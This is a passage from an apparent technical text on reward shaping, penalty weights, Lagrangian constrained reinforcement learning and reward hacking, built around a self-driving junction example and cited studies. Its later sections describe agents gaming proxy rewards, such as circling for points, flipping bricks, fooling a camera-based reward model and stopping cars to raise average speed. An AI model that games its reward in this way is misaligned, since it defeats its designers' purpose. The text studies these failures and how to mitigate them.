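The shaping term may not cancel if the range of the shaped estimate is changed. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor of crash risk to help generate dangerous traffic for testing self-driving cars. Because crashes are rare, it adds a shaping term with the potential κ/d, where d is the distance to the nearest opposing vehicle and κ is a constant. The network learns the risk minus this potential, and the program adds the potential back to recover the risk. But the network can output only numbers between 0 and 1. If the true risk is 0.3 and the potential is 0.5, the network should output −0.2, but the lowest it can output is 0,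 so the final estimate is at least 0.5. The estimate can never fall below κ/d, even when a nearby vehicle poses little danger.

At the junction, a potential that depends only on the state would hardly help, because the danger comes from the decision to cross, and in a narrow gap such a potential raises or lowers the values of both actions together. A potential that also depends on the action works better. The designer can use the risk model's estimate for crossing, −12 in a narrow gap and 7.8 in a wide one, as the potential, which amounts to starting the car's estimates at those numbers.

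Suppose the car then crosses a narrow gap five times without crashing, by luck, and each crossing moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome. The estimate rises from −12 to only −3, so the car still prefers to wait. Without the potential's advice, the estimate would have risen from 0 to 4.1, and the car would probably have kept crossing until it crashed.

Overestimates of risk can persist here too. If the model wrongly rates the risk of wide gaps at 0.20, the car keeps avoiding them unless an occasional random action leads it to correct the estimate. Pessimistic potentials therefore conflict with methods that explore by assuming the best about anything untried. Grześ cites a result that one such method, R-max, still explores optimistically under shaping if every potential is at least the true value of its state.

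Once the estimates are accurate, the car crosses in wide gaps and crashes about 20 times per 1,000 episodes, just as it would without shaping. A more pessimistic potential can reduce crashes during training, but it cannot make the best policy more cautious than the true reward does. If 20 crashes per 1,000 episodes are too many, the designer has to raise the crash penalty or limit the risk separately.

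## Choosing penalty weights, and using constraints instead

A designer who finds 20 crashes per 1,000 episodes too many can put a larger weight on danger or set a limit on it. The weight sets how much delay or rule-breaking is acceptable to avoid a crash, so it controls the crash rate only indirectly. Changing it still looks simpler than adding a limit because it is a single number in the existing reward.

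### Weights as exchange rates

When a reward adds several terms together, the weights set exchange rates between them. At the junction, crashing instead of crossing safely lowers the return by 110, and each step of waiting lowers it by 0.1. One crash is therefore equivalent to 1,100 steps of delay, and the car should wait up to 11 extra steps to cut its crash probability by one percentage point. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.5 for each step spent too close to the car in front, 220 such steps are equivalent to one crash. The trained policy will reflect that rate even if the designer picked 0.5 only because training went well with it.

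Adding a risk penalty of λp to the existing crash penalty raises the effective loss per crash from 110 to 110 + λ. Crossing a wide gap is then worth 7.8 − 0.02λ, and waiting out the episode is worth −5. The two are equal at λ = 640, so the car never crosses when λ is higher than that.

| λ | Value of crossing a wide gap | Best policy | Crashes per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | Cross at the first wide gap | 20 |
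| 100 | 5.8 | Cross at the first wide gap | 20 |
| 500 | −2.2 | The same, but give up after 28 steps | 20 |
| 632 | −4.84 | The same, but give up after two steps | 15 |
| 638 | −4.96 | The same, but give up after one step | 10 |
| Above 640 | Below −5 | Never cross | 0 |

(The earlier threshold of 635 was for a car that keeps waiting until a wide gap comes, so it included the average delay.)

Raising the penalty weight to about 600 hardly changes the crash rate, because no gap is safer than a wide one and the car can reduce the risk further only by not crossing. The crash rate then drops from 20 to 0 over a narrow range of weights. A designer who wants to halve the crash rate without stopping the car from crossing has to find a weight between 635 and 640.

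### Freezing before learning to drive

The threshold of 640 applies to a car that already recognises wide gaps. If crossing carries an average crash probability p, it is worth 10 − (110 + λ)p, which is better than standing still for the whole episode only if

λ < 15/p − 110

With p = 0.02, this gives a threshold of 640. A car that cannot yet tell the gaps apart has an average risk of 0.11, which lowers the threshold to 26. With λ = 100, this car does better by standing still, and once it stops crossing, it gets no more experience from which to learn the difference between wide and narrow gaps. Its return stays at −5, although a skilled car would get 5.7 under the same reward. Zhang and Guo's lower bound on λ does not prevent this, since it only rules out weights that are too small.

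*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) describes the same problem. Returns are low early in training, so a large fixed penalty can outweigh them, and the agent may learn to avoid the penalty while ignoring the task. *RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case, a penalty with no reward for the outcome, and success fell to zero in every run. The paper recommends always pairing a penalty with a reward for completing the task.

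Another remedy is to start with a small weight and raise it as the agent improves. At the junction, λ could start below 26 and rise towards 190 once the average risk of crossing has fallen to 0.05. Tying these increases to measured risk is safer than tying them to training time, because a slow learner might otherwise face the full weight too soon. The low initial weight allows more crashes early on, so this approach suits simulators better than real roads. The designer must still choose the final weight, which determines the final objective. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adjusts the weight during training for a similar reason. In its grid-world tests, only a suitable weight gave both high reward and acceptable cost.

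### Setting a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm apart from the reward. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a limit d on its expected total:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected return of policy π and J_C is its expected cost per episode. Suppose the limit at the junction is 0.01, or 10 crashes per 1,000 episodes. The best policy is then to cross if the first gap is wide and otherwise wait for the whole episode, with an expected return of 1.4. Crossing at wide first gaps already brings the expected cost to the limit, so the car cannot take any later gap.

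The usual way to solve such a problem combines the two quantities in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The training program improves the policy for the current λ, then updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. While λ stays fixed, λd is a constant, so the policy simply maximises J_R − λJ_C. The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is therefore a penalty weight that the program tunes automatically. It rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint.

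Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1,000, and the car learns the best policy for each weight before the next update. The car's cost is 0.02 and the limit is 0.01, so λ rises by about 10 per update. After 64 updates it reaches about 637, where the cost equals the limit and λ stops changing. The program finds the narrow range, so the designer doesn't have to search for it. But for most of those updates the car crashes about twice as often as the limit allows. The method aims to satisfy the constraint only by the end of training, so it does not suit learning on a real road.

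Automatic tuning can also cause freezing. A car that crosses blindly has a cost of 0.11, which would raise λ from 0 to 100 in one update, well above the threshold of 26. But a frozen car has no crashes, so λ then falls by 10 per update until the car tries crossing again. With a fixed weight of 100, the car would stay frozen.

### Is a limit easier to tune?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared fixed weights with multipliers on a supervised learning task. They required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. Of the 20 fixed weights they tried, 14 left the average near 50% and six pushed it to 75% or more, so none hit the 70% target. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, and 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the closest fixed weight. They concede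 that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight.

They also show that in some problems no fixed weight gives the constrained solution. The junction has a mild version of this problem. If the limit is 12 crashes per 1,000, the best policy within it takes a wide gap at the first step and, if the first gap was narrow, takes a wide second gap 40% of the time. At λ = 635, taking and refusing the second gap are worth the same, so the shaped reward gives the agent no reason to choose 40%. At any other weight, the best policy's crash rate is either at most 10 or at least 15 per 1,000.

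However, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used reinforcement learning package, warns that results are sensitive to both the initial multiplier and its step size. Large values can lead to low reward, and small values to constraint violations.

At the junction, a large step can make λ oscillate. With η = 5,000, λ reaches 600 after 12 updates and 650 after the next. At 650 the car stops crossing, so λ falls back to 600 and the car starts crossing again. This repeats for more than 100 updates. The car has an average of 10 crashes per 1,000 episodes over these updates, exactly as required, but each policy either crashes 20 times per 1,000 episodes or never moves, and the designer gets one of these two policies whenever training stops.

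In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain such swings by comparing the multiplier update to integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is too high, so it may already be too large when the cost falls to the limit. They add one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) similarly explains that the multiplier lags behind a changing policy, and estimates the change so that the update can compensate for it.

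Augmented Lagrangian methods add an extra penalty for violations, which damps the swings. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that this steadied both the multiplier and the policy. Its full method took nearly three times as long to train as a standard Lagrangian version of SAC.

### How the methods compare

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation in 2017. It keeps each policy update small enough to predict its effect on return and cost, then chooses the best update that should stay within the cost limit. The theory covers every update, not just the final policy, but in practice the predictions rely on estimates from limited data.

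A year later, Tessler and colleagues put the multiplier into the reward, so the agent receives r − λc at each step, where c is the cost. The value estimate changes fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. They tested this on six simulated robots that had to keep average motor torque below 25%, and compared it with four fixed weights. The table shows the results for four of the robots.

| Robot | Fixed λ = 0.1: torque, reward | Adaptive λ: torque, reward |
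|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |
| Walker | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

The same fixed weight was too weak for the swimmer, stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward and worked well for the ant. For the walker, this weight did better than the adaptive one. The adaptive method slightly exceeded the limit on three of the six robots. The fixed weights tested were 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, so a designer who tried values in between could probably have done better than these results suggest.

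Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made a more thorough comparison in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on eight benchmark tasks, each with two cost limits. For each task, they tried 25 fixed weights, picked the best one for each limit, and compared it with the standard multiplier update and Stooke's version. The study took 2,480 training runs.

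No method was consistently best. The standard update kept average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, and the other two methods did so in nine each. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of Stooke's method, without the term for rising cost, so it might do better with tuning. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, comparing returns alone would have favoured Stooke's method, which earned 22.3 against 6.6 for the standard update, even though its cost of 27.5 broke the limit.

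The effect of a limit also depends on its value. For a simulated hopping robot, raising the limit from 25 to 400 left the return of the standard update at about 1,683. In other tasks, a small change in the limit greatly changed the return. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods at several limits.

Lagrangian multiplier methods still dominate safe reinforcement learning that does not use a model of the environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). The SAC-based version needs less experience than constrained policy optimisation but has no formal safety guarantee.

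### Limits on averages

A limit on expected cost permits rare disasters. If the average cost per episode must not exceed 1, a policy can have no cost in 999 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the next. A limit on conditional value at risk could rule out such a policy.

The average cost over training runs can also be within the limit when individual runs exceed it. In the comparison by Spoor and colleagues, Stooke's method had an average cost of 16.8 over ten runs on a simulated running robot with a limit of 25. The standard deviation was 28.3, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues suggest that designers might train with a stricter limit than they need.

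*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own multiplier, so that safety in one state does not offset danger in another. In the paper's tests on eight tasks, this method had fewer violations during training than methods with a single multiplier. But it adds a network to train, and that network has little data on states the agent rarely visits.

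### Dividing risk between reward and cost

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses both a reward and a constraint. The reward covers actual outcomes, with −10 for hitting a vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and +25 for arriving. The constraint uses a separate cost for predicted danger. For each road user, the program multiplies an estimated collision probability by the likely severity and takes the highest value along the planned path as the risk. The cost adds together the average risk, the inequality of risk between road users and the worst possible harm, however unlikely.

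Keeping a crash penalty in the reward is sensible because a constraint gives no incentive to stay below its limit. Suppose the junction reward paid +10 for leaving the junction whether or not the car crashed, with a separate limit of 50 crashes per 1,000. The car could then save time by crossing one in five of the narrow gaps it meets, using up the crashes the limit still allows.

Li and Okhrin trained their system in 1,300 traffic scenarios based on real recordings and tested it in 75 others. The table gives the average risk to other road users.

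| Training method | Risk to others |
|---|---|
| Reward only, without the risk cost | 0.398 |
| Risk cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 |
| Limit of 0.6, without prioritised replay | 0.165 |
| Limit of 0.6, without a memory network | 0.213 |
| Limit of 0.6, full system | 0.071 |

Prioritised replay trains more often on steps where the predicted reward or cost was badly wrong, which gives rare dangerous moments more influence. Without it, the constrained system did no better than the one with a penalty, so the full system's low risk cannot come from the constraint alone. The study reports only one version of the penalty, and another weight might have worked better.

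Tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.6 lowered the full system's risk from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071, so the limit did influence behaviour. But it does not correspond to a crash rate. Li and Okhrin gave each of the three parts of the cost a weight of 3.33, and these weights determine how the parts trade off against each other. Their collision estimate is also a score rather than a probability. When the predicted paths overlap, it depends on the distance between the car and the other road user's expected position, and it equals 1 if the two positions coincide, however uncertain the prediction.

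### A constraint aimed at known exploits

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests whether a cost can stop an agent from gaming its reward. A robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the training reward is the change in that count, plus potential-based shaping. The robot can raise the count by covering dirt with a rug or picking it up, but the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

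The first agent trained for 500 episodes on the sensor reward. The second trained for 800 episodes with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying dirt. It also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch.

| Result in the final test | Sensor reward only | With penalties and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
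| Dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The penalties probably helped, since covering dirt earns a reward of 1 from the sensor but a penalty of 2. But the experiment does not separate their effect from the effects of the demonstrations and the longer training, and it uses only one layout. The penalty weight never changes and training enforces no limit, so the method is an ordinary penalty, although Osei calls it constrained.

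Osei also proves that, in this environment, the total sensor reward equals the dirt delivered plus the number of times the robot cheated. The second agent's total is 3, with 2 for dirt delivered and 1 for cheating. It covered nothing, so that 1 must be dirt it was still carrying at the end, although the paper describes the policy as free of abandoned dirt. The paper gives the first agent's total as 2, which does not fit with both agents starting from the same layout and finishing with a reading of 23.

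Discounting may explain why the penalty for abandoned dirt was weak. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 20 steps later is discounted to 0.72, less than the reward of 1 for picking up the dirt. The network's input also omits the time remaining, so the robot cannot take into account how soon the penalty will come.

The proof suggests a hard constraint that allows at most K instances of cheating per episode. The dirt delivered would then be at least the sensor reward minus K in every episode. Osei did not test this version. It would also permit a robot that cleans nothing, since with K set to zero, the dirt delivered and the sensor reward would both be zero.

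### What the designer still has to specify

One objection to constraints is that they only move the specification problem into the cost function and its limit. Osei's cost supports this objection, because it lists the two ways of cheating that the designer already knew about. A cost based on a faulty risk model has the same weakness. With the earlier underestimate of 0.02 for narrow gaps, a car that crosses immediately appears to meet a limit of 20 crashes per 1,000 but crashes 110 times.

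The way a constraint is enforced can also create new errors. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) examines a method that multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a termination probability that rises with the violation. This shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If a robot earns 1 for its task and loses 3 for using too much power, its net reward is −2. A violation with δ = 0.5 improves this to −1. The paper avoids this by making every reward term non-negative, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high use.

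The designer still has to choose the limit, even with a good cost function. At the junction, a limit of 20 crashes per 1,000 changes nothing, a limit of 10 leaves the car standing in half of all episodes, and a limit of zero stops it from ever crossing. If none of these is acceptable, the car needs better options, such as a safer place to cross.

But a limit has an advantage over a weight when the cost measures something observable. Anyone can count crashes and check whether there were more than 10 per 1,000, whereas a weight of 637 does not describe an outcome. Ramirez and colleagues add that relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the requirements, while lowering a weight can look like routine tuning. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, such as a smooth ride.

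## How agents exploit shaped rewards

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, as the car did when it stood at the line for 44 steps to collect its bonus. Researchers call the training reward a proxy because it stands in for the true reward. Shaped rewards, risk penalties and learned costs are all proxies.

### A formal definition

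Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the expected return of each policy under the proxy, J_proxy, with its expected return under the true reward, J_true. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

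Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. In this example, a designer can safely leave rooms out of the proxy as long as their combined value to the owner is no more than that of any single room the proxy rewards.

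The condition becomes much stricter once the robot can act at random. Under the first proxy, cleaning only the attic, and doing so 60% of the time, is worth 0.6, while always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0. The owner would value them at 0.6 and 1, which reverses the ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

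The proof is short for agents with a memory. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. The returns can be rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. An agent that follows the best policy in a random 70% of episodes and the worst in the rest then averages 0.7 under both rewards. If another policy got 0.6 under one reward and 0.8 under the other, this mixed policy would be better under the first and worse under the second, so the rewards would be hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore give every policy the same rescaled return, which means they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents without a memory and to sets of only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

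Potential-based shaping passes this test because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Most other bonuses fail it, even those that leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose the car at the junction gets 0.08 for each step it waits, which is too small to change the best policy. A car that never crosses now has a return of −1.0 instead of −5.0, while one that crosses at the first step, whatever the gap, still has −2.1. This reverses their order, so the proxy is hackable. A car that can tell the gaps apart will still learn to cross at the first wide one, but one that cannot yet do so gets a higher return by standing still and may stop learning there.

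The theorem therefore shows that a harmful policy change exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts cases where a very good policy has a low proxy return even if the agent would never come across that policy. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could also solve climate change. They show that for any finite set of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be unhackable, although a later paper found that this needs one more technical condition. They recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a trained policy before deploying it.

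### Collecting the same bonus repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the goal is far away, half a lap of a 50-metre-radius circle brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer, and the other half takes it back. The agent was rewarded for the first half and lost nothing in the second, whereas a potential-based reward would have penalised the second half enough to cancel the reward for the first.

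OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course but get no direct reward for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it reflected the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

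The researchers who trained the agent used the game's score unchanged as the reward, so there was no separate reward for finishing quickly that shaping could have left intact. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) nonetheless treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Making the reward for the targets potential-based would have removed the loop but also most of the reward, so the designer would first have had to add a true reward for winning the race.

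### Satisfying the measurement without the outcome

The reward can also measure the wrong thing. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the researchers also rewarded earlier stages, including grasping the brick. The brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table.

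As Krakovna and colleagues explain, one version of the program based the reward on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the agent flipped the brick over to make that face point upwards. A fuller test would also include two conditions that are obvious to a person but easy to leave out of a program: the top face must be above the bottom one, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick.

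The simulation can also be inaccurate. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. The designer had measured the right outcome but assumed that walking was the only way to achieve it.

### Ending an episode, prolonging it and staying at a limit

Penalties can give an agent a reason to end an episode early. In the robot example, which was calculated rather than observed, the robot lost less by falling quickly than by staying upright. The incentive exists whenever the penalties still to come exceed the penalty for ending the episode. A large enough penalty for ending the episode, or a reward that never falls below zero, removes the incentive.

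Agents can exploit a survival bonus by staying alive without playing the game. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to play Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. In one version, they rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents used a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The stopped plane met no enemies, so these agents kept collecting the survival reward.

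Popov and colleagues report a related problem with the robot arm, which sometimes did not try to stack the bricks because it would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The arm received 0.25 for each step it held the brick and 1 for each step the bricks were stacked, in episodes of 150 steps. With 90 steps left, holding the brick is worth 22.5 and a successful stack is worth about 90. If a failed attempt earns nothing more, trying is better only when it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. An unskilled arm therefore earns more by holding the brick, so it gets no practice at stacking.

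A reward with a threshold encourages the agent to operate close to that threshold. In the torque experiments by Tessler and colleagues, the policies for three of the robots settled close to the limit. This is reasonable if the limit marks exactly what the designer will accept, but less safe if the designer meant it to include a margin or if the measurement is inaccurate. For example, if a car receives a fixed penalty for a headway below 2 seconds and any reward for faster progress, it will follow at 2.0 seconds because a longer headway gains it nothing. If its sensor reads 0.1 seconds too high, the real headway will be 1.9 seconds, and the car will break the rule on every journey without being penalized.

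One way to avoid such a threshold is not to reward distance at all. highway-env's *Rewards*, part of the documentation for a driving simulator, describes a reward of this kind, kept as simple as possible. The designers expect the agent to learn to keep its distance because the car in front could brake at any time. This works only if the agent encounters enough sudden braking in training, so the rarity of accidents is again a problem.

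### Learned rewards and learned risk models

A designer who cannot specify the outcome can train a network to recognise it, but an agent can exploit the network's mistakes too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a reward model learned from people who watched a robot hand on camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment with Atari games in which researchers trained a reward predictor, stopped updating it and let an agent optimise against it. The agent ended up with a high predicted score but a low actual score.

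Clear evidence that agents exploit learned risk models in the same way is harder to find. It would have to show the estimated risk falling during training while the accident rate stayed the same or rose, and rule out ordinary failures to learn. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) comes closest. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen after each action, and some systems use one to predict safety costs. The paper discusses evidence that real costs can differ from predicted ones, and that policies trained with a cost limit can still break it during training. It concludes that keeping predicted costs within the limit does not prove that the predictions are right. It also cautions that the evidence does not show that the world model caused every failure.

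*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking to errors in the model of the environment, with the reward held fixed. A model is exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The earlier simulator is exploitable in this sense because it underestimates the risk of narrow gaps and so wrongly ranks crossing at once above waiting for a wide gap.

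The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, unless the model ranks them all correctly or ranks them all equal. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies guarantees that a safe but imperfect reward exists, but this guarantee does not extend to models. The paper also corrected the theorem about finite sets. It derives a planning horizon within which exploitation stays below a chosen size, so a designer who relies on a simulator can reduce exploitation by keeping the horizon short.

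Another precaution is to train the risk model to overestimate the chance of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) does this, and checks whether an action's estimated risk is below a threshold before the agent takes it. The agent then has fewer underestimates to exploit, but the model makes more overestimates, which tend to persist.

### Larger networks with lower true returns

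Pan and colleagues carried out the first systematic experiments on whether more capable agents exploit rewards more. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in motorway traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, playing Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine faulty proxies and divided the faults into three kinds:

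- misweighting, where the proxy has the right variables but the wrong weights
- ontological errors, where the proxy uses different variables to represent the same aim
- scope errors, where the proxy measures the right thing in only some places or at some times.

For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes and measured both returns. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

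| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true return fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the slip road | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
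| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces score | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true return fell in five of the nine cases, including only one of the four with misweighted proxies but four of the five whose proxies had the wrong variables or scope. That fits the block-flipping case, where no reweighting would have helped. But the researchers invented the faults themselves, so the proportions do not show how often real reward functions fail.

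The traffic experiment with average speed is an example of an abrupt fall. Cars on a slip road had to merge onto a motorway, and the agent controlled some of them. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition, and warn that extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

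They also varied capability in other ways. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both returns, then kept raising the proxy return while the true return fell. This proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. It had caused no fall in true return when they varied network size, so the table understates the problem. In the traffic task, rounding the car's acceleration to finer steps lowered the true return and left the proxy return about the same. In the COVID task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true return, without clearly raising the proxy return.

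A proxy reward that correlates well with the true reward can still be a bad one. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 episodes for each policy they checked. It was positive, and often strongly so, in every task except the one where cars stopped merging, but the true return still fell. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for the same agents early in training, so checking it early would have given too favourable a result.

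### Why stronger optimisation can make things worse

Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. In the junction example, a wider range can lower the true return even though the reward function stays the same. Suppose the car again gets 0.2 for each step it waits. The table compares three cars, each following the best policy available to it under the shaped reward.

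| What the car can do | Best policy it can find | Shaped return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every wide gap alike | Cross at the first wide gap | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Also choose at random | Cross about one wide gap in nine | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Also see how much time is left | Wait until six steps remain | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The first car behaves well only because it has no policy for collecting the bonus and then crossing. Its other options are to cross at once or never cross, and both have lower shaped returns. Each new ability raises the car's shaped return but lowers its true return. A designer who tested only the first car would conclude that the bonus was harmless, but adding a clock to the car's inputs would make it linger at the line.

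*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a geometric explanation by Karwowski and others (2024) for why the true return often rises before it falls. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. While the policy's point is inside the solid, moving it towards a higher proxy return can also raise the true return. Once the point reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and doing so to raise the proxy return may lower the true return.

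*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a second effect, in which optimisation makes rare errors common. Suppose the proxy wrongly gives its highest score to 1% of candidate policies. A designer who picks a candidate at random gets one of these 1% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 candidates raises this to about 10%, and picking the highest-scoring of 500 raises it to about 99%. The proxy is equally accurate each time, so its accuracy on typical candidates is a poor guide to its accuracy on the one selected. The paper adds that an incomplete proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking, since a simple score can still rank the outcomes of a particular task correctly.

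Both 2026 papers deal mainly with language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also finds that strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation. It lists remedies such as keeping the policy close to its starting point or stopping training early, but notes that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward. At the junction, a weaker agent collects less of the waiting bonus, but the bonus still rewards the wrong behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, so that exploiting the flaws of one is less likely to be rewarded. The experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) give more direct evidence than a survey on whether capability itself causes the harm, because they changed one aspect of the agent at a time, but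 they used much smaller networks than current systems.

Better optimisation of a proxy reward can also raise the true return. In the Riverraid task that rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks generally steered better and lived longer, which raised the proxy return, and they passed more checkpoints, which raised the true return. The flaw in the proxy mattered only for agents that found the bug.

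### Doing the task, but worse

Many shaped rewards cause failures less obvious than a boat circling in a lagoon while on fire. The agent does the task, but not as well as it could. One of the grasping rewards used by Popov and colleagues led the arm to pick up the brick in a way that made it unsuitable for stacking, a fault that appeared only at the next stage. Similarly, the penalty for lane changes that Knox and colleagues criticise can discourage a car from moving over for a pedestrian, so that it arrives on time but passes too close.

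The definition by Skalse and colleagues does not separate these cases, because it counts any fall in the true return, however small. They suggest ignoring falls below some threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the threshold using a base policy, such as typical human driving. Under its definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' and uses it to show when a corrected reward is safe from hacking.

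Whether a policy counts as reward hacking then depends on the base policy it is compared with. The car that waits for its bonus has a true return of 3.2. It is hacking its reward relative to a careful driver, who gets 7.7, but it improves on a car that pulls out blindly and gets −2.1. A designer who replaces a poor policy with this one would see a lower crash rate and might never learn that a return of 7.7 was possible.

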